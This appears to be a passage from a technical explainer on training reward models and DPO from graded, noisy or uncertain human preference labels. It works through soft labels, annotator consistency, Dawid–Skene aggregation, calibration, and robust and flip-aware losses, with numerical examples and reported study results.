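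Two other popular methods use the strength of a preference but set no finite target for the gap. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the gap, so a stronger preference needed a wider gap before the loss became small. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". According to the textbook, they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew. For HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, researchers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. In both methods, the model can always lower its loss on a "slightly better" pair by widening the gap further.

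### Why finer scales reduce noise

Someone still has to choose the values of z. Liu and colleagues define the right value for a pair as the share of the population that would prefer A. They then assume that the average of the annotators' graded answers equals that share, and name this assumption after the "wisdom of the crowd". A single annotator can be far off as long as the errors cancel out, but the assumption has to hold for whichever scale the form uses.

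Suppose 80% of people would prefer A, and annotators can answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The assumption holds if 40% of them call it a tie and 60% choose A, because 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. It also holds if nobody calls it a tie and 80% choose A. The average answer is 0.8 in both cases, but individual answers vary more in the second.

| Possible answers | How annotators answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20% say 0, 80% say 1 | 0.16 |
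| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 40% say 0.5, 60% say 1 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 80% say 0.75, 20% say 1 | 0.01 |

In this ideal case, one answer on the five-level scale is as precise as the average of 16 yes-or-no answers. We can turn the three-level answers into yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin for every tie. The average stays at 0.8, but the coin tosses add noise. Annotators must add similar noise when a form has no tie option.

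The loss is linear in z, so every scale that meets the assumption gives the same expected loss. Liu and colleagues prove that a finer scale also gives an equal or lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit random noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee of performance on new data. The proof also covers DPO.

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on labels at four levels of detail. They took the "true" probabilities from a larger reward model and drew the coarser labels from those. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models whose examples were unlike the training data.

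| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. The amount of detail in the grades made little difference on data like the training set, where all the models scored between 93% and 94%.

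A second experiment kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the share that were ties. When a quarter were ties, accuracy on RewardBench stayed at about 77% for Llama and rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma. Larger shares gave mixed results, and when all the comparisons were ties, the models learned almost nothing, because giving every response the same score satisfies every label. Ties improved the models' probabilities much more than their accuracy. Training on hard preferences alone had made Gemma very overconfident, and its cross-entropy against the larger model's probabilities fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 when a quarter of the comparisons were ties.

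Liu and colleagues generated the labels to satisfy the assumption, so these experiments show what happens if it is true, but not whether people's answers satisfy it.

### What people mean by "slightly better"

People often use "slightly better" to describe the size of a difference, which can be small even when everyone agrees which response is better. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, told its annotators to choose "slightly better" for marginal differences, and had pairs of responses that differed only in punctuation or a few characters. About 18% of the annotators' choices were "slightly better". Nearly everyone prefers a sentence without a typo, so the right z for such a pair is close to 1. Setting z to 0.75 creates an error that adding annotators does not average out. For typos, AlpacaFarm was more accurate in treating these answers as ordinary preferences.

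Liu and colleagues advise defining "slightly better" in the instructions to mean that 75% of the population would prefer this response. This removes the ambiguity about typos, but annotators must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, as with the question about "100 crowdsourced workers" in CIFAR-10S. Their predictions may be poor, so a project should show some pairs to a larger group and check whether "slightly better" responses win about 75% of the votes.

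Groups of annotators can also use the same scale differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset annotated by two companies. Annotators from one company most often chose "better", while those from the other, who judged responses in languages other than English, gave more hedged ratings. The first company may have trained its annotators to give strong judgments, or the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. If training explains the difference, no single value of z for "slightly better" suits both groups.

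*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the best check on whether individual annotators are consistent, though the sample is very small. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) they had first rated "slightly better", and in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) they had first rated "much better". The researchers kept only the "much better" answers because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent.

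The same figures are better evidence for soft labels. If an annotator has a fixed chance p of choosing a given response each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A p of 0.75 gives 62.5%, close to the observed rate for "slightly better". The rate for "much better" corresponds to a p of about 0.85, well short of the certainty in a hard label. But the samples are so small that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The repeats also measure how stable one person's choice is, which may differ from the share of people who agree with it.

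A reward model can also learn the meaning of each grade from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places thresholds along the range of possible score gaps and trains them together with the reward model. The probability that an annotator's answer falls at or below grade k is σ(ζₖ − Δ), where Δ is the score gap and ζₖ is the threshold above that grade. If the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a gap of 1 gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better", 20% of a tie and 18% of the two "worse" grades together. If annotators are reluctant to say "much better", training can raise the top threshold, and nobody has to decide what percentage the words stand for.

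Afsharrad and colleagues compared this method with margins, scaled losses and soft labels, using three language models and two datasets. Averaged over the six combinations, the version with symmetrical thresholds scored 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for scaled losses, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. It beat all three in only three of the six combinations, so its advantage is not reliable. The soft labels used arbitrary values from 0.65 to 0.95, and their poor result suggests that such numbers should not be chosen by intuition. When the researchers shifted the training labels by one grade, the threshold method's performance barely changed, which suggests that it can tolerate a group's habit of overstating or understating its preferences.

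Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need to measure the size of a preference separately from how many people share it. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over one with a mistake, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same large score gap, although correcting the medical advice matters far more.

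The proof uses two models, one better on a medical prompt and the other better on a style prompt. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their comparisons are identical, so a training method that uses only the comparisons must select the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

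Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The payments were hypothetical, and annotators reported that the question added about 6–10% to their time. The researchers then changed DPO to fit the gap between the two responses' scores to the stated amount. The resulting model gave the preferred response about as often as one trained with ordinary DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when larger amounts counted for more (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). It had learned to favor what annotators said they would pay for, which is useful if those amounts reflect importance. The amounts don't measure doubt, however, because an annotator can be unsure which of two drug doses is right and still consider the choice extremely important.

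### Two ways to put soft labels into DPO

Conservative DPO uses the graded loss directly. If h is DPO's score gap and p is the soft label for the preferred response, the loss is

−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h).

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, propose a different loss:

−log σ((2p − 1)h).

The name comes from replacing each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, which simplifies to the factor 2p − 1. This factor is 1 for a certain preference, 0.1 for a label of 0.55 and 0 for a tie.

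The next table shows how hard each method pushes the scores apart. A negative number means that it pulls them together.

| Method and label | Push when the gap is 0 | Push when the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, hard label | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Geometric averaging, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Conservative DPO, 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Geometric averaging, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

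The two methods start out the same and then diverge. Conservative DPO uses the 0.55 label as a target and pulls the gap back strongly once it exceeds 0.2. Geometric averaging uses the label to give the pair less weight, and keeps pushing weakly to widen the gap. It gives ties no weight, so for ties it has the same effect as Llama 3's practice of discarding them.

Furuta and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with both losses. The table shows how often its responses beat those of a larger PaLM 2 model.

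| Task | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Conservative DPO did worst where moderate labels were most common, although a method for using doubt should help most there. On average, it was still the best of the three methods at predicting which of two responses the rater would prefer. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to between 61% and 67% on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which were unlike the training data.

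Furuta and colleagues attribute this contrast to how chatbots produce text, which in their tests meant picking the most probable word at each step. If the training data contain many mediocre responses, a model that faithfully reproduces people's preferences can still assign the highest probability to a mediocre one. Training the model to favor the preferred responses more strongly than the labels justify moves it toward better ones. On this account, the graded loss suits a developer who needs trustworthy probabilities from a reward model, and geometric averaging is worth trying for one who only wants better text from DPO.

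The larger PaLM 2 model, rather than people, provided the soft labels in these experiments. It also judged the results, so the win rates measure how often one AI rater preferred each method's responses. Human doubt may follow a different pattern from the model's, and human labels can also mark the worse response as better, which needs a separate correction.

### Preference strength in recent datasets and models

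HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, is a large public dataset of graded human comparisons, with 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. The annotators compared two responses on a six-grade scale, which ran from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other and had no option for a tie. They could also mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three answers that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number.

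This rounding creates ties that no annotator reported. Suppose two annotators find response B slightly better (+1 each) and one finds A slightly better (−1). The average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues include such pairs in the dataset but leave them out when they train reward models. A soft label of 2/3 for B would have preserved the majority's preference and trained the reward model toward a score gap of 0.69.

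NVIDIA has used graded judgments to train its language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning about two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same approach, with training data that include HelpSteer3 and part of a public collection of chatbot comparisons.

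Other developers have added a tie option. The reward model in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a model for the online retailer Shopee, can output "A", "B" or "tie". When it compares the chatbot's response with a reference answer, the chatbot gets a reward of 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss, so the reward doesn't distinguish between matching the reference and beating it.

### Three answers that look like a tie

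Many annotation forms offer one button for three different responses. An annotator may find two correct answers to "What is the capital of France?" equally good, be unable to tell which of two doses of an unfamiliar drug is right, or have no view on whether "Hi there!" is better than "Hello!". Llama 2's lowest grade combined "negligibly better" with "unsure", and the middle grade in Afsharrad and colleagues' method covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure which one is better".

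A label of 0.5 suits a pair of answers that the annotator considers equally good, because it teaches the reward model to give both the same score. When the annotator can't tell which of two doses is right, 0.5 accurately records their belief but is a bad training target, since one of the doses may be dangerous and the model would learn to score them equally. Such pairs should go to someone with the right expertise. If nobody is available, leaving them out is safer. When people have no view, the pair can be left out because there is little to learn from it.

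Draws are too common for developers to ignore these differences. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. The site's rating system treated a draw as evidence that two models were equally able, so it moved their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, draws included, by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system.

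Draws had little to do with the gap between the two models' ratings and more to do with the question. They were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, though these figures depend on GPT-4.1's judgments of difficulty and objectivity. Two models can give equally good answers to an easy question without being equally good in general. That is a problem when ranking models, but a reward model scores individual responses, for which "equally good" can still be correct.

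The simplest remedy is to give annotators separate buttons for "equally good", "I can't tell" and "I have no preference". Annotators must then know which one applies, and some will still choose a response because they think the task requires it.

### Are the answers preferences at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should establish whether people's answers reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

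Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot, so it depends on the wording or what comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or careless reading. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, reflects a view the person would express again under other conditions.

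Their most striking examples come from two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, an annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

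The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions can't be generalized to all ratings. Three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers judged to differ only in wording give a better indication of how common inconsistency is. For these requests, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

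In the paper's main result, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The researchers measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of requests. They then repeatedly drew five annotators from the full pool, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half, and took the majority verdict.

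This supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The verdict changed for 17 requests with the consistent half and for 11 with the inconsistent half, so some borderline requests seem to flip whenever the panel changes. Removing half of the annotators at random would show how many. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because a careful annotator who distinguishes between mild and severe requests within a theme can look inconsistent.

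According to the abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that number is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about half as much. Still, the more consistent annotators judged requests more harmful, so the inconsistency was not random noise that cancels out.

Some defenders of current practice reply that a statistical model can account for the inconsistency. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, then 0.75 is a reasonable soft label. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for answers that change with irrelevant wording. Pure non-attitudes do limited damage because random choices average out to 0.5 and only add noise. A habit of choosing the first response is worse because it teaches the model something false, however many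 people share the habit.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the content. A stronger objection is that both datasets consist of ratings on a 100-point scale, and choosing between two concrete responses is easier. The researchers agree that many such choices, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

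Cost is a weaker objection. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 answers, 500 repeats add $250. Reversing the order of the two responses in some repeats would also reveal a habit of choosing the first one. The repeats also show how often people stand by "slightly better", which is some evidence for the project's value of z.

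## Correcting for mistakes nobody reports

Repeating a comparison can expose an annotator's slip, but annotators label most items only once. Someone who confidently misreads an X-ray as "no pneumonia" reports no doubt, so there is no stated confidence to correct. Researchers who know how often annotators make such mistakes can still correct for them without knowing which labels are wrong.

### Correcting with known error rates

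Suppose radiologists mark "yes" on 80% of the X-rays that show pneumonia and on 10% of those that don't. In a large collection, they mark "yes" on 45%. If π is the true share with pneumonia, the expected share of "yes" labels is

0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.70π.

Setting this equal to 0.45 gives π = 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%. In general, if s is the rate of "yes" on true positives, f is the rate on true negatives and q is the observed share, then

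π = (q − f) / (s − f).

The observed 45% is close to the truth only because the errors partly cancel. Missed cases remove ten points and false alarms add five. If just 2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, the radiologists would mark "yes" on 11.4%, nearly six times the true rate.

The same rates turn each hard label into a soft one. When half of the X-rays show pneumonia, a "yes" is right 0.40 / 0.45 = 89% of the time, and an X-ray marked "no" still has a 0.10 / 0.55 = 18% chance of showing it. When 2% show it, a "yes" is right only 14% of the time.

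Dividing by s − f also magnifies any error in the observed share. With 1,000 labels, that share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which becomes 2.2 points after division by 0.70. If the radiologists instead said "yes" to 50% of true positives and 40% of true negatives, an observed 45% would still give a true share of 50%, but the standard error would grow to 16 points, and a 95% interval would run from about 19% to 81%. Small mistakes in the rates also matter more when s and f are close. If s were 48% instead of 50%, the answer would change from 50% to 62.5%, whereas the same two-point mistake in the original 80% rate would change it only to 51.5%. When the two rates are equal, a "yes" carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

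The project can use the error rates to train a classifier in two ways. It can adjust the model's prediction for the expected errors before comparing it with the label, so that a 90% chance of pneumonia becomes a 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 73% chance of a "yes" label. It can also correct the loss by combining the losses for both possible labels so that the result equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. Methods for preference data use both approaches.

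### Estimating the rates without known answers

If a project has items with known answers, it can count its annotators' errors on them. Without such items, it can use a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which alternates between estimating the true labels from the annotators' error rates and estimating the error rates from those labels.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label six X-rays.

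| X-ray | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Starting probability of pneumonia | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | 78% |
| 4 | No | No | No | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | 33% | 12% |
| 6 | No | No | No | 0% | 2% |

The starting probability for each X-ray is its share of "yes" votes. These probabilities add up to 2.67 expected cases of pneumonia out of six, or 44%. Ben said "yes" to X-rays 1 and 2, which account for 1.67 of those cases, so his estimated rate of saying "yes" is 1.67 / 2.67 = 62.5% for patients with pneumonia. The same two X-rays account for 0.33 of the 3.33 expected healthy patients, so his estimated rate for healthy patients is 10%. The corresponding rates are 87.5% and 20% for Ana, and 75% and 30% for Cleo.

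The next step uses these rates to update each X-ray's probability. On X-ray 2, Ana and Ben said "yes" and Cleo said "no":

pneumonia: 0.444 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.0608,

no pneumonia: 0.556 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0078.

The new probability is 0.0608 / (0.0608 + 0.0078) = 89%. X-ray 3 also had two "yes" votes, but its probability is only 78% because Cleo says "yes" to healthy patients more often than Ben does.

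The method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. With so little data, the estimates drift to extremes, where Ana appears never to make a mistake and every probability is 0% or 100%. Real projects therefore need many labels per annotator, or a prior like the imaginary answers that stabilized the corrections for stated confidence.

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer, as Dawid–Skene does, helps when annotators miss positives more often than they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated this case with three annotators per item. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Weighting each vote by the annotator's overall reliability did no better than majority voting. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested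 six statistical models of annotators on four language datasets and also describes such models as better than majority voting at finding the right labels.

Dawid–Skene treats all items as equally hard. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and models the probability of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 60% of the time on an item with β = 0.2.

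### Independent and shared mistakes

Multiplying the three annotators' rates is valid only if their mistakes are independent once we know the true label. Independence is also what lets us learn the error rates from agreement alone. If two annotators are right with probabilities a and b, whichever answer is true, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

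Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 74% of items and with Cleo on 66%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is Ana's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. This assumes that all three are right more often than wrong, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

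Now suppose Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time and learned the same faulty rule, so they agree on 95% of items. Ana agrees with each of them on 66%. The equations now wrongly rank Ana last, with an estimated accuracy of 67%, compared with 97% for each of the other two.

Annotators who hold a minority view can also be treated as unreliable, even when they make no mistakes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports this problem with Dawid–Skene on DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and moved most of the probability to "unsafe", so it is a poor choice when the aim is to preserve the annotator distribution.

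Shared mistakes are especially common when language models do the labeling. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had also labeled. If φ is the average correlation between two models' mistakes, k models are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset, φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models like them could never raise this above 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6.

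The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% predicted if their mistakes had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct, so some of the models' shared mistakes may be defensible readings. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, so people's mistakes also overlap, though less than the models' do.

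Some newer methods model how annotators' votes depend on each other. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) do this in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, so that two annotators who tend to err together count for less than two independent ones. They report better results than with the classical methods on three real datasets, and warn that ignoring this dependence can produce confident but wrong labels.

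### Whether the combined probabilities are calibrated

Dawid–Skene produces a probability for each label, which a project could use as a soft label. Singer, Arab and colleagues describe *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (October 2026) as the first study of whether such probabilities are calibrated. They compared several methods for combining labels on 39 human-annotated datasets with known reference labels. The table shows the average ECE before and after two corrections. CrowdFM is a neural network trained on artificial examples to combine labels.

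| Method | No correction | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| GLAD | 13.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| CrowdFM | 12.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

Without correction, all four methods were poorly calibrated, but in different directions. Vote shares were underconfident, while the other three methods were overconfident.

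Vote shares can be underconfident. Suppose ten independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, and seven say "yes" while three say "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that "yes" is correct are (0.7 / 0.3)⁷⁻³ ≈ 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%, but the vote share is only 70%. Singer and colleagues prove that as the number of annotators grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the annotators are, on average, almost never wrong. This criticism applies to questions with one right answer, since a 70% vote share on a contested question can accurately describe what annotators think.

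Singer and colleagues also prove that a method using the correct error rates would be perfectly calibrated. Dawid–Skene has to estimate those rates, sometimes from very few labels, and it counts shared mistakes as separate pieces of evidence. Both problems could explain its overconfidence. The theory also assumes that mistakes are independent, which they list as a limitation.

Shared mistakes might improve the calibration of vote shares by accident, because they lower the majority's accuracy and so bring it closer to the vote share. On one set of 800 text pairs, vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9% for human annotators and 1.5% for a group of language models.

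The averaging correction combines a method's probabilities with vote shares and Dawid–Skene's probabilities before temperature scaling. It helps vote shares most, but Dawid–Skene does slightly worse with it than with temperature scaling alone. Dawid–Skene followed by temperature scaling therefore seems a reasonable choice for factual labels, though the project still needs some items with known answers to set the temperature.

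### Robust DPO

An annotator who means to choose response A but clicks on B leaves a record that looks as certain as any other. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded preference has the same probability ε of being flipped in this way. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded preference and L′ is the loss for the opposite preference, their robust loss is

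[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

At a noise rate of 20%, the weights are 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2 / 0.6 = −0.33. To see why this works, let L_A be the loss for preferring A, which is the correct preference, and L_B the loss for preferring B. The record is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so the average robust loss is

0.8 × (1.33L_A − 0.33L_B) + 0.2 × (1.33L_B − 0.33L_A) = L_A.

The effects of the wrong labels cancel out, so the loss is on average the same as it would be with correct labels. This is the X-ray correction with s = 1 − ε and f = ε.

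Smoothing instead uses the same noise rate to make the model less certain of every recorded preference. With a smoothing rate of 20%, conservative DPO has the loss 0.8L + 0.2L′. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the records are flipped, the share of records that favor A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. With enough data, the model learns a different preference under each of the three losses.

| Loss | Learned chance that a person prefers A | Score gap |
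|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 2.20 |

The flips have already pulled the records toward 50%, and smoothing pulls them further. Robust DPO undoes the flips.

The cancellation works only across many similar pairs. On any single pair, robust DPO pushes the scores apart harder than ordinary DPO does, even when the record is wrong. At a noise rate of 20%, the extra push is 0.33 and doesn't shrink as the scores separate, so the loss for that pair can keep falling without limit. A model that memorizes individual pairs would confidently learn the wrong ones. Smoothing is safer in that case because it sets a finite target for the gap between the scores.

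Higher noise rates also require more data. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, robust DPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with correct labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a noise rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the recorded preferences are random, so no correction is possible.

One test of robust DPO trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the source of correct preferences. With 40% of the training preferences flipped, robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. On the flipped data, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, with an assumed noise rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama 2's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

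The theory treats the noise rate as known, and in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by trying several values. If 74% of the records for a pair favor A, it might be that 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the records are wrong, or that 74% prefer A and all the records are right. To distinguish these cases, a project could include some pairs with an obviously better response and count how often annotators choose the worse one. Slips are probably more common on difficult pairs, though, so this would underestimate the noise rate.

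### How many recorded preferences are wrong

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
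| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nearly two in five labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, were flagged, which would be alarming if they were all wrong. But a flag shows only that a model disagrees with the label, and the model may be wrong. Pan and colleagues say only that the flagged samples "potentially" contain noise.

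Much of the difference in estimated noise may also come from the datasets' formats rather than from wrong labels. Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge one response at a time, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are twice the number of comparisons in the training set, so they probably ran Cleanlab on single responses too. In HH-RLHF, though, "rejected" means only that the annotator preferred the other response. An excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one is correctly labeled "rejected", but a model that sees it alone is likely to predict "chosen", so Cleanlab may count the label as an error. SHP also consists of comparisons, whereas the three datasets with low estimates rate each response separately.

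Other estimates vary widely. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites two studies that put the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%. For two other preference datasets, the rates of disagreement and error mentioned earlier suggest that about 8% of examples contained a plain mistake.

These estimates lead to very different corrections. Robust DPO's weights are 1.10 and −0.10 at a noise rate of 8%, and 2.77 and −1.77 at 39%. If 60% of the records for a pair favor A, the corrected estimate of the true preference for A is 62% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one. A project that mistakes disagreement for error would therefore train its model to give a near-certain preference on a close question.

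Im and Li treat mistakes and doubt as separate kinds of noise. In their model, mistakes flip every preference with the same probability, while doubt mostly flips close ones. This is because the chance of recording the better response as preferred is σ(gap / ω), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores and a larger ω means more doubt. With ω at 2, the better response is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 52% when it is 0.2.

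They also show that when the better and worse responses are easy to tell apart and there is enough data, the model still chooses correctly on nearly all new pairs, even if many labels are randomly flipped. This makes sense because flips at a fixed rate below 50% never change which response has more support. At a 20% flip rate, a true preference of 90% becomes 74%, and one of 60% becomes 56%. Correction matters more when data is scarce or when developers need to know how strong a preference is.

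### Errors that depend on the item

Errors that cluster on particular items can do more damage. If annotators choose wrongly on 60% of comparisons between long technical answers, collecting more labels only increases the model's confidence in the wrong choices.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability ε. They estimate it with a logistic regression on the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the responses' current DPO scores. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, the loss is

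−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This method adds the expected labeling errors to the model's prediction instead of removing them from the loss. If the model gives the recorded preference a 90% chance of being correct (p = 0.9) and the label has a 20% chance of having been flipped (ε = 0.2), the predicted chance of the recorded preference is 74%. At ε = 0.5, the pair has no influence on training, and above 0.5 it pushes the model toward the opposite preference. Training alternates between updating the language model and the flip probabilities.

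The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often another language model, acting as the judge, prefers the model's responses to those it gave before preference training.

| Preferences flipped by the researchers | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, Xu and colleagues | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, Xu and colleagues |
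|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |

The method's gains are large when many labels are flipped, but the test favored it. Xu and colleagues scored each pair with another logistic model based on the same kinds of features, then flipped the preference in every pair above a threshold. They made the task harder by letting their method use only response length, but real mistakes may follow a pattern that no such model can represent. Without added flips, the method improved accuracy by almost five points and left the win rate unchanged.

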